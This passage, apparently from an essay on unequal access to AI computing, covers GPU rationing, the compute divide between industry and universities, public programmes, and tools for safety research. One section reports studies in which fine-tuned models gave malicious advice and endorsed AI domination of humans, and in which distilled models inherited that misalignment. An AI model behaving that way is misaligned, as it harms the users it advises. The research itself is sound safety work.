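Large companies ran short as well. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research division at Nvidia, said his teams wanted more GPUs, but Jensen Huang would tell him they had already been sold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called dividing up GPUs inside his company "pain and suffering", according to Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*. Working for a big company evidently doesn't guarantee a researcher enough computing, since the company may prefer to make money from the chips.

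### Tools that can be copied and tools that must be rationed

Anthropic and a student in Lagos can both download PyTorch. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. GPU time is rival, because the student can't use a particular H100 while Anthropic is using it, so somebody has to decide which of them gets it.

Price partly decides who gets GPUs, but commitment can matter more. Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 GPUs, and a frontier developer offers $3 per GPU-hour for all of them for three years. Fifty small laboratories would pay $3.50, but they need GPUs only now and then, and together would fill about 70% of the hours. The neocloud would earn an average of about $2.45 per available GPU-hour from them (0.7 × $3.50). It would earn more from the developer, and the three-year contract would also help it borrow, so the small laboratories would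 lose out despite offering a higher price.

In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (2026). One of IREN's customers agreed to prepay about 90% of the cost of the GPUs it would use over five years. A university department funded one grant at a time can't make commitments like these.

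Rationing also lets suppliers favour or exclude customers for reasons other than money, as Google does with free notebooks. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* says the instruction was verbal and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

Small groups lose nothing when a frontier developer starts using a free framework, and they may gain from the bugs it fixes. But if the developer rents another 50,000 GPUs, small groups pay more or wait, at least for a while. The long-run effect is less clear, because large buyers also give companies a reason to build data centres. The rush of 2023 led to so much building that H100s were cheap by 2025, and the excess supply of late 2026 may make Blackwells cheap too, though too late for a research group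 that had to finish a project in March 2026.

### Single GPUs on marketplaces

People who needed only one GPU had a much easier time. Vast.ai was advertising single H100s from $1.87 an hour in February 2026, the first month that SemiAnalysis marked on-demand rental as sold out. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page on the Akash marketplace's own website, gives a price of $2.73 for a single H100 there in November. Sarı gives a median of only $1.79 at another provider, Lium. At that price an 800-hour project costs $1,432, barely more than at the contract rate of October 2025, and doesn't require a year's commitment.

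Many projects don't need an H100. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to fine-tune a small language model or run most of the models that people download from the Hub. Its median price in November was $0.48 an hour, so 800 hours would cost $384.

These low prices are less dependable than they look. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 57% of RTX 4090 listings, although some of the rest may not have reported their stock. Prices can also change quickly when there are few sellers. On 14 November the cheapest A100 (the H100's predecessor) on Vast.ai cost $0.53 an hour, twice the price a week earlier, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. But $0.53 is still very little, and a researcher who can wait a few days will often find a better offer.

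The finance chief of Lambda, a GPU rental company, said at an event held by The Information that it has more than 10,000 customers. He disputed the common assumption that only a handful of hyperscalers want to rent GPUs.

A group that needs 64 linked GPUs for three weeks will struggle to rent them on the marketplaces. Most individual sellers don't have that many, and providers with bigger customers waiting want a longer commitment. In spring 2026 such a group was probably worse off than either a student fine-tuning a small model or a frontier developer with a five-year contract. Some academics in such groups can apply to public computing programmes, which allocate GPUs by the merit of a proposal rather than by price.

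## Who does AI research after a decade of open tools

After free tools appeared, universities without much money published a smaller share of the research at leading AI conferences, at least up to 2019. Their share should have grown if the tools had levelled the field. The usual explanation is the compute divide, the gap in computing power between large firms and most universities and small groups. There is good evidence that this gap exists, but much less on whether free tools widened it or slowed its growth.

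### Who gained and who lost at the conferences

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences focused on AI, and the other 47 covered fields such as software engineering and mobile computing. Computer scientists publish their most important work at conferences rather than in journals, so these papers are a reasonable guide to who leads the field.

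Ahmed and Wahed took 2012 as the turning point. That year a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image recognition contest, surprising most observers, and deep learning soon took over much of AI. They combined non-AI conferences into a weighted blend, called a synthetic control, that closely matched the AI conferences before 2012. Their estimate of deep learning's effect is the gap between the AI conferences and the blend after 2012.

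| Authors from | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Estimated change at AI conferences after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | 67 | +40 |
| Ranked 51 to 100 | 35 | no clear change |
| Ranked 101 to 200 | 32 | no clear change |
| Ranked 201 to 300 | 20 | −14 |
| Ranked 301 to 500 | 22 | −6 |

The estimates adjust for the size of each conference. A loss of 14 papers means 14 fewer than these universities would have had at a conference of that size, so some of them may still have published more than they did in 2011.

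The pattern holds up fairly well. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they ran the same test on software engineering conferences, or when they used 2009 as a false date for the breakthrough. With a different university ranking, the elite universities' gain halved to 19 papers, and the loss for those ranked 301 to 500 was no longer statistically significant. Universities ranked 201 to 300 still lost about 15 papers.

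Firms increased their output mostly by writing papers with universities. These joint papers rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers by firms alone rose by only 8. Most of the partners were elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the firms had computers and private data, and the elite universities had people who knew how to make deep learning work. The table counts a joint paper once for each group. When Ahmed and Wahed instead divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the elite universities' gain fell from 40 to 18, and universities ranked 51 to 200 turned out to have lost ground too.

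They are less convincing on the cause. They attribute the divergence partly to computing power because the large firms published more on deep learning topics, which require a lot of computing power. But a company that can afford thousands of GPUs can also afford the best researchers. Large firms hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and a department that loses its deep learning professor will publish less no matter how many GPUs it has.

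### Fewer large models from universities, more research on companies' models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone produced around 81% in 2022.

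The computing used to train notable models had been doubling roughly every six months, or a thousandfold in five years, and few university budgets grow that fast. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams reported. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) by an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of proteins. Even with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, its training used less than 1% of the computing behind the largest industry model.

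Many academics turned to studying models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied Google's BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, almost 3% of that year's conference papers. Open models therefore kept academics involved in research they could no longer afford to do from scratch. This also made them somewhat dependent on the companies, because a university that can't train a large model can only study the inner workings of those that somebody releases.

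Universities still produce most of the papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Hao and colleagues sorted papers submitted to eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 by the senior author's employer, and counted 4,851 from academia and 1,425 from industry. Almost half of the accepted papers were about running finished models, 36% were about adapting them, and only 13% were about training a model from scratch. Meta's open-weight Llama was the most common model.

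Academia produces more than three times as many papers as industry, but it now produces almost no large models. The two counts measure different kinds of leadership. A university group can discover why a language model makes a certain mistake without having any say in what the next model will be like.

### What researchers are short of

In the summer of 2022, Georgetown's CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what had mattered to the success of their most significant recent project. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from the 533 who answered in full or in part. About 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing and 51% for unique data.

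About half of the survey's respondents said they would hire people first if their project's budget doubled, and about a fifth said they would buy computing first. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or staff more often than for lack of computing, and 43% had never rejected a project because of insufficient computing.

Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding projects. However, academics may have been using slower chips, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge, so similar hours may not mean similar computing power. Academics were also more likely to report that their need for computing had grown faster than their access to it.

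*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) gives a gloomier picture of natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Of the 312 people surveyed in July 2021, 57% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked computing power. Among the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. The 88% with the least access had 9.7% of the GPUs, while 15 people had 86%.

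A few answers largely determine that last figure. One respondent reported 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of the survey's total, and people who share a company's cluster may each have counted all of it. These large answers do not affect the finding that more than half of the respondents had fewer than eight GPUs.

When Lee and colleagues compared particular groups in industry and academia in pairs, they found no statistically significant difference in GPU access. Researchers at small companies had few GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments. The largest gap was between a few people with very large clusters and everyone else, including most people in industry.

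The two surveys can be reconciled, since a professor can want another engineer more than another GPU and still have to cancel an experiment because the department's cluster is full. In the CSET survey, too, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing. Heavy users of computing worried about it most, so an average over the whole field understates their concern.

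Researchers also adapt to the computing they have. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop*, describe academics who had come to accept limited computing and chose topics to fit it. Suppose a group gave up training language models in 2019 and now works on small medical datasets. It may honestly report that it rarely rejects a project for lack of GPUs, because it stopped thinking of projects that need many GPUs years ago. Surveys that ask about rejected projects therefore probably understate how much computing has shaped research.

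Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, and the people who answered may not be typical. CSET had contact details for about 31,000 researchers, and fewer than 2% of them took part. Lee and colleagues received no answers from Africa.

### Does more computing make research more influential?

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper, then multiplied the number by the chip's peak speed. For example, a paper that reports eight GPUs, each with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second, scores 2,400 trillion. They could calculate this score for 5,360 of the papers.

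In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported GPU capability. They received only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. About 14.5% of these papers were in the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers of the same year, venue and topic, adjusting for team size. Papers with ten times as much GPU capability ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations. A typical paper written with four GPUs would be at the 50th percentile, and a similar one written with forty would be at about the 53rd or 54th. Beyond the other factors, hardware explained less than half a percent of the variation in rank.

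Most of this research also uses fairly little computing power. The median paper in 2025 reported hardware about as powerful as four A100s. Hao and colleagues likewise found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper on foundation models, although a few huge projects pulled the mean up to 46. They also found that rejected papers at one conference, ICLR, had used slightly less computing on average than accepted ones, but the two groups' usage overlapped almost completely.

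So a small group can do respected work, but this doesn't show that the compute divide is harmless, because Chen and colleagues studied only accepted papers. Suppose a hundred university groups each have a good idea that needs 64 GPUs they can't get. Those ideas never become papers, so they can't lower the citation figures for small groups. The published papers could show no relation between computing and citations even if the shortage had prevented a lot of valuable research.

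Chen and colleagues ranked papers within each topic, which may hide another part of the effect. Papers on language model agents used more hardware than papers on syntax. If extra GPUs let a group move from syntax to a more fashionable topic, the group may gain many citations without rising in rank.

Papers are also poor records of the computing behind them. Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers with their first authors and found that 46% had used more GPUs than the paper mentioned, often for experiments it left out. A student who sends a million questions to a company's chatbot may report no GPUs at all, even though answering them took a lot of computing in the company's data centre.

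### Why a widening gap does not show that the tools widened it

Free tools spread in the same years that the computing needed for leading research increased sharply, so a study comparing 2010 with 2020 measures the combined effect of both changes. The two laboratories from the first section are an example of why this matters.

As before, the small laboratory needs 10 weeks for software and 10 weeks for experiments, which the large one runs in 2. Then the computing needed for a publishable project quadruples. The small laboratory still has one GPU, so its experiments now take 40 weeks, while the large one buys four times as many GPUs and still runs them in 2. A free framework cuts the software phase to one week for any laboratory that doesn't already have software as good.

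The table shows how many times as fast the large laboratory is.

| | At the start | More computing needed, no free framework | More computing needed, free framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory already had good software | 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 | 50 ÷ 3 = 16.7 | 41 ÷ 3 = 13.7 |
| Large laboratory wrote its software by hand | 20 ÷ 12 = 1.7 | 50 ÷ 12 = 4.2 | 41 ÷ 3 = 13.7 |

In both rows the large laboratory pulls further ahead between the start and the end. But the free framework made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been in the first row, and much larger in the second. A historian can observe only the first and last columns, but would need the middle one to tell whether the framework narrowed or widened the gap.

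Ahmed and Wahed's synthetic control estimates what AI conferences would have looked like without the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, not what they would have looked like with the breakthrough but without free frameworks. Theano and Torch already existed in 2012, and would still have existed if that year's ImageNet contest had gone differently.

The timing also doesn't show whether the tools are responsible. The estimated gain for large technology firms was small until about 2014 and grew much faster from 2016, soon after Google released TensorFlow. But between 2014 and 2016, training on 10 to 100 GPUs at once had also become common, and large companies were starting to use chips of their own design.

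The tools also helped to drive up the demand for computing. Software that can split a model across a thousand GPUs makes a thousand-GPU project practical, but only for somebody who has the GPUs. A downloadable model lowers demand, because its users can skip the most expensive stage of the work. The middle column holds computing needs fixed, so it leaves out part of the tools' effect.

### What a fair comparison might look like

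Economists have made such comparisons for earlier tools. Ahmed and Wahed cite Agrawal and Goldfarb's 2008 study of Bitnet, a computer network that linked universities before the modern internet. Bitnet made it easier to work with distant colleagues, and researchers at middle-ranked universities gained more than those at elite ones. A 2010 study by Ding and colleagues similarly found that information technology helped scientists at non-elite universities most.

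These studies show that a shared tool can narrow a gap. But a deep learning framework makes a GPU cluster more valuable, and Bitnet had no comparable effect on expensive equipment. Bitnet also reached universities one at a time, so researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting. They can't make that comparison for PyTorch because it became available worldwide on the same day.

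One way around this is to compare topics that need only one GPU with topics that need hundreds. If frameworks helped small groups, universities ranked 201 to 500 should have gained share in the one-GPU topics after 2015, even while they lost share in the others. If they lost share in both, rising computing needs could not be the whole explanation, and the frameworks or industry's hiring of professors would account for more of the loss.

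For a second comparison, researchers could find cases where a company released a good open model for one language but not for a similar one, and check whether small groups working on the first language began to publish more relative to large ones. For a third, they could follow Rock's approach and identify which laboratories had the most to gain. Groups that were writing gradients by hand in 2015 should have gained much more from TensorFlow than groups that already had their own well-made software.

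None of the studies of the compute divide makes a comparison like these. Rock's finding that TensorFlow was worth most to firms with AI-skilled staff suggests that a tool's value depends on what its users already have, but the finding is about share prices. A reasonable guess is that frameworks and open models kept many small groups doing research that rising costs would otherwise have forced them to give up, while the largest companies pulled ahead mainly because they could buy more computing power. The thousands of academic papers that use Llama and a handful of GPUs are consistent with this guess, but also with others.

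### Public computing programmes

Governments can try to narrow the divide more directly by buying computing and giving it to researchers. The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It combines computing, data, models and software from government and companies. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, with contributions from more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

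That month NSF began turning the pilot into something more lasting. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the suppliers, train users and manage the website where researchers access the resources. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one. Earlier proposals would have spent $2.25 billion on it.

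American researchers usually get time on national supercomputers by writing a competitive proposal that explains what they will do and what they expect to find. Their jobs then wait in a queue. Gil and Jha explain that this suits AI research badly because a team exploring a new method often can't predict which experiments it will need, and a long queue can make it miss a conference deadline. Many groups prefer to own a few GPUs that are always available, even though graduate students then have to repair the machines and update the software.

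Competition on merit may also favour universities that are already strong. Gil and Jha report that institutions with only one or two AI professors, or without a PhD programme, rarely have access to the experience and coaching needed to use national machines. A large department with someone who has written twenty successful proposals may win more of the free computing than a small college where a professor is writing her first, even if the college has the better idea. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidising computing alone could worsen inequality, because groups also need data and skilled people to use it.

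The number of projects doesn't measure how much computing NAIRR supplies, since one project might use 100 GPU-hours and another 100,000. Any such programme must also choose whether to spread its computing across many projects or concentrate it. A hypothetical programme with 1,000 H100s would have 8.76 million GPU-hours to allocate each year. Divided among 800 projects, that is about 11,000 hours each, which is a great deal for a university group. If the programme instead used all its hours to train one model, with each chip running at 30% of its peak speed, it would do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 2% of the recent frontier training run estimated earlier.

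NSF has largely accepted this limit. Ellen Zegura, who leads its computer science directorate, said in January 2026 that NSF would be "priced out" of the highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wanted many researchers to have access to the level just below, close enough that a promising idea could still move up.

A newer $100 million programme will support up to ten regional computing hubs. NSF will spend its share on coordination, staff and training, while universities, states, companies and philanthropists contribute towards the computing. The whole programme is worth about one 450th of what Anthropic committed to a single specialist AI cloud provider in 2026. In November the chip company SambaNova (2026) announced that a $5 million NSF award, including $3.5 million for hardware, would triple the size of a Texas system that runs finished models for researchers across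 the country. Much academic research now needs this kind of computing, though it won't help anyone train a large model.

China has put more public support behind training large models. Besiroglu and colleagues report that government-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence offer unrivalled funding and computing, and that Chinese research organisations account for a notable share of the large models made outside industry. They suggest that the compute divide may therefore be smaller in China. Researchers in such laboratories can work at a scale that 11,000 GPU-hours would not allow, but concentrating computing there leaves less for everyone else. Britain's AI Research Resource, like NAIRR, aims to widen academic access.

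Besiroglu and colleagues want public programmes to favour work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety and models for under-resourced languages. This would make a general-purpose resource partly a targeted one.

Public programmes could also help to show how much difference access to computing makes, which the studies of the compute divide leave open. When a programme funds only proposals that score above a cutoff, the groups just above and just below it are probably very similar. Comparing what they publish over the next three years would show the effect of the computing, including on projects that never became papers.

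## What safety researchers gained from shared tools, and from tools built for them

Safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, and when they apply for public computing they compete with every other kind. They can still gain a great deal from general-purpose tools, and a few tools exist specifically for their work.

### How small the field is

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts research articles by topic. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Newer figures imply about 3%. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The same calculation for AI as a whole gives about 1.85 million articles. The increase may not be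 a real trend, because ETO improved its underlying data in between. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same six years.

Even the 3% figure depends on a broad definition of safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world "with minimal adverse side effects". Robustness, explainability and bias all count. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in fog would probably qualify, although it has little to do with AI systems escaping human control.

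*How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds a larger share, even though it defines safety more narrowly and counts fairness and explainability separately. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Safety is evidently more popular at these conferences than in the many routine applied papers that ETO also counts, and ETO's data stop in 2024, before much of the growth.

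Few people specialise in AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff pages and publications. Readers thought some of the guesses were too low, including 30 people for Google DeepMind. One pointed out that each update had also raised the figures for earlier years, which suggested that the latest count was 50% to 100% too low. Even doubling the technical estimate to 1,200 would leave it far below the 4,138 people who contributed code to PyTorch in three and a half years.

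The estimate leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, and they may write most of the papers. Of 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences, only 150 had a verified link to one of the specialist organisations or funders that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* tracks. Most of the other authors are presumably ordinary machine learning researchers, who would use PyTorch and the Hub whatever they studied.

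### A safety study made from shared parts

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or endorsing AI domination of humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is worrying because companies routinely fine-tune models on narrow tasks. Betley's team used OpenAI's models and open-weight ones, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Edward Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect in much smaller open-weight models by fine-tuning them on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. The smallest had half a billion parameters, so a student could repeat the experiment in a free online notebook.

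In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and four colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, investigated how the bad behaviour spreads. They took most of what they needed from elsewhere.

| Part | What the team used | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Models to fine-tune | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 3 7B | Meta, Alibaba and Ai2, as free downloads |
| Training examples | Questions and answers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, as a paid service |
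| Removal of near-duplicates | all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the Hub's most downloaded model | Free download |
| General test questions | Written by Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, as a paid service |
| Grading | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google, as a paid service |
| Computing | One H100 or H200 for each training run | Not stated |

The team built 12 training sets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one). Each set had 4,100 questions with harmful answers. In one example, a user who feels well on an antidepressant asks about stopping it, and the answer is to go ahead without seeing a doctor. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each set and tested every copy on all 12 combinations. An answer counted as misaligned if Gemini scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which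 excludes gibberish. A person checked 400 of the answers and agreed with Gemini on roughly nine in ten.

The task affected misalignment much more than the subject did. OLMo models trained on harmful tutoring gave misaligned answers to 63% of the test questions on average, compared with 24% for those trained on harmful summaries. The averages by subject ranged only from 46% to 48%. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical advice should therefore also test it on advice about other subjects, since checking only medical questions could miss most of the misalignment.

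### What the study would have cost without them

The team trained three models on each of 12 training sets, for a total of 36 runs of 20 to 75 minutes each. It then retrained each of the 36 misaligned models on good answers from each of the 12 combinations, another 432 runs, and found that good answers of almost any kind repaired the model. If the repairs took as long as the original training, all 468 runs needed between 156 and 585 GPU-hours, which would cost about $550 to $2,070 at the median advertised H100 price of October 2026. Testing and other experiments would add to this, but a university group could still afford it.

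Training the Qwen model alone from scratch would have been far too expensive. Alibaba used up to 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 family. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 14-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly 1.5 million H100-hours, or $5 million at the same price.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also saved labour in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning their open models with Axolotl, a free program built on PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries. They copied Turner's training settings, including the learning rate, which let them compare their results with the earlier ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) works on a larger scale, fine-tuning eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets, for 104 combinations. For each combination, it also trains a matched control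 with the same settings but harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on a subject such as medicine isn't enough by itself to cause it.

Researchers can also fine-tune some OpenAI models without open weights, through a paid service. Tagade and colleagues used it for GPT-4.1. In one experiment, they tested whether confusing a model about its identity would make emergent misalignment worse. They showed the model pairs of news summaries, one its own and one by Anthropic's Claude, and trained it to say which it had written. They assigned the labels at random, so half were wrong on average. This confusing training made emergent misalignment worse in the Qwen model and in one from ByteDance. The team couldn't measure the effect in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's automatic safety checks rejected every version that had gone through both the confusing and the harmful training.

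OpenAI has good reason not to host a model that recommends dangerous things to people, but the check it uses to block such models also stopped a safety experiment. The researchers could finish the experiment only because two Chinese companies had published models without such a check.

Other experiments require more than a model's text output. Askin and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". In one version, the teacher supplies the probability it assigns to every possible next token, but commercial services usually return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. In another, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores each token.

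The students picked up the teacher's misalignment under both training methods, even though they practised on questions unrelated to its harmful training. Misaligned OLMo teachers gave bad answers 47% of the time. Students that trained on the teachers' text did so 26% of the time, although the team had first filtered out the unsafe answers, and students that wrote their own answers did so 37% of the time. This also matters to developers, who use distillation to make cheaper models, because filtering a misaligned teacher's text is not enough to stop students from picking up its misalignment.

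### Where the shared tools ran out

The Carnegie Mellon team also wanted to know whether a model's original training makes emergent misalignment worse later. Nobody can answer that by fine-tuning a finished model, so Askin and colleagues built an artificial language with its own subjects and tasks, and trained small models on it from scratch. They used the design of the smallest GPT-2 and trained each model on about 250 million tokens, which would take about two and a half hours on a free T4 running at 30% of its peak speed.

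For a hard task, the rate of misalignment on other tasks and subjects rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of "bad" data in the original training set rose from about a third to all of it. There was no such effect for an easy task. It is unknown whether real language models behave this way, because repeating the experiment on them would mean training several from scratch. The team calls this computationally prohibitive, though a frontier developer could do it.

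Shared tools therefore greatly raised these researchers' output on some questions and hardly at all on others. University groups previously couldn't study how fine-tuning changes a finished model, and now they can do so cheaply. Frontier developers gained much less, since they already had models to study. University groups are still at a disadvantage on questions about original training and the newest closed models, which may be one reason company researchers appear so often as co-authors. Of the 2,328 conference safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 107 have authors from Google DeepMind and 74 have authors from OpenAI.

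### Tools built for safety research

Most tools designed with safety in mind add something to the general-purpose ones.

| Tool | What it provides | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Software for recording and changing a model's internal values | Anyone |
| Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI | 16 language models with 154 saved checkpoints each | Anyone |
| Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind | Ready-made tools for interpreting Google's Gemma models | Anyone |
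| National Deep Inference Fabric | Remote access to the inside of very large open-weight models | Researchers with an account |
| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Software for testing what models can and will do | Anyone |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Free time on 256 A100 GPUs | Safety researchers who apply |

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote the first version of TransformerLens in 2022. A typical experiment with it starts with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, that value probably carries information about the place. This takes only a few lines of code in TransformerLens, but the library relies on PyTorch for the calculation and on the Hub for the models.

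Gemma Scope helps researchers interpret a model's internal values. At each step a model holds a list of a few thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For example, if a model's state were just (5, 7) and the dictionary contained "French text" as (1, 1) and "a question" as (0, 1), the state would be 5 × French text + 2 × a question, with zero for every other feature. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the original list accurately and for using few features at a time.

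Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of these autoencoders for the first Gemma Scope, in 2024, and released a version for newer models in December 2025. It estimated that the first used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. By the usual rule of thumb, that is around 60,000 H100-hours, or over $200,000 at October 2026 prices. A small group can download the trained autoencoders and start looking for a feature that is active when a model lies. This helps academics a great deal, although it also makes Google's models more convenient to study than others.

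The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project led from Northeastern University, lets many research groups study very large models on shared hardware that none of them could afford alone. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than eight H100s can hold. The Fabric keeps a single copy running. Researchers send it short programs that specify which internal values to read or change, and it returns the results.

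Several of these tools turned out to be just as useful for other purposes. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same data in the same order, so that researchers could see how abilities and memorised text appear as a model grows. The Mamba paper, which introduced a faster alternative to the usual language model architecture, then used Pythia for capabilities research, as a baseline to show that its own models were better. Inspect can also be used for both safety and capabilities research. A user gives it a set of tasks, a model and a scoring rule, and it runs the test and records every step. It can check whether a model would help build a weapon, but its library of ready-made tests also includes the coding and mathematics benchmarks that companies use to measure progress.

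### Human feedback: a safety method that made chatbots better

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method rather than software, which came partly from alignment research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula. They used about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two short clips, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

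Language models learn in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

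Training with human feedback, a method that alignment researchers had helped to create, made frontier developers' products much better, and OpenAI showed its commercial value in 2022. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same kind of method, came out that November and set off the rush for GPUs.

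In January 2023, Christiano concluded that the work had probably done more good than harm. He thought alignment researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising systems whose answers people can't check unaided. He accepted that RLHF had made AI more commercially attractive, but he thought companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, so the method had not brought dangerous systems much closer. He also argued that holding it back would have left people underestimating what the models could do, and that progress might have been more sudden once they found out.

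Critics disagreed, including Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. They argued that ChatGPT's success had drawn a great deal of money, talent and competitors into AI, and that even a modest contribution to that success did serious harm. Many also doubted the benefit of RLHF because it rewards answers that *look* good to the people judging them, so a capable model might learn to hide its faults. On this view, the method made AI systems easier to sell but left the most dangerous problem unsolved.

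The disagreement depends mostly on what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano can point out that a simpler method, training the model to imitate answers written by people, also made GPT-3 considerably more helpful in OpenAI's experiments. A somewhat worse ChatGPT might therefore have appeared around the same time. But investors and the public reacted to a particular product, and nobody knows whether a worse one would have had the same effect. Christiano was also judging his own work. His argument that a substitute would have come along is fairly convincing for the technology, but less so for the investment boom.

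It is clearer that frontier developers gained the most commercially. The method was public, but using it on a leading model required access to the model, a large computing cluster and many paid evaluators, and frontier developers had all three.

A safety method that frontier developers never use won't protect many people. Tagade and colleagues note that frontier deployments already include one defence against emergent misalignment, called inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training to behave badly, so that it links the bad examples with the instruction and is less likely to behave that way by default. This requires almost no extra resources and no additional training data, and it benefits both the developers and everyone who uses their models.

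### Which kinds of targeting work

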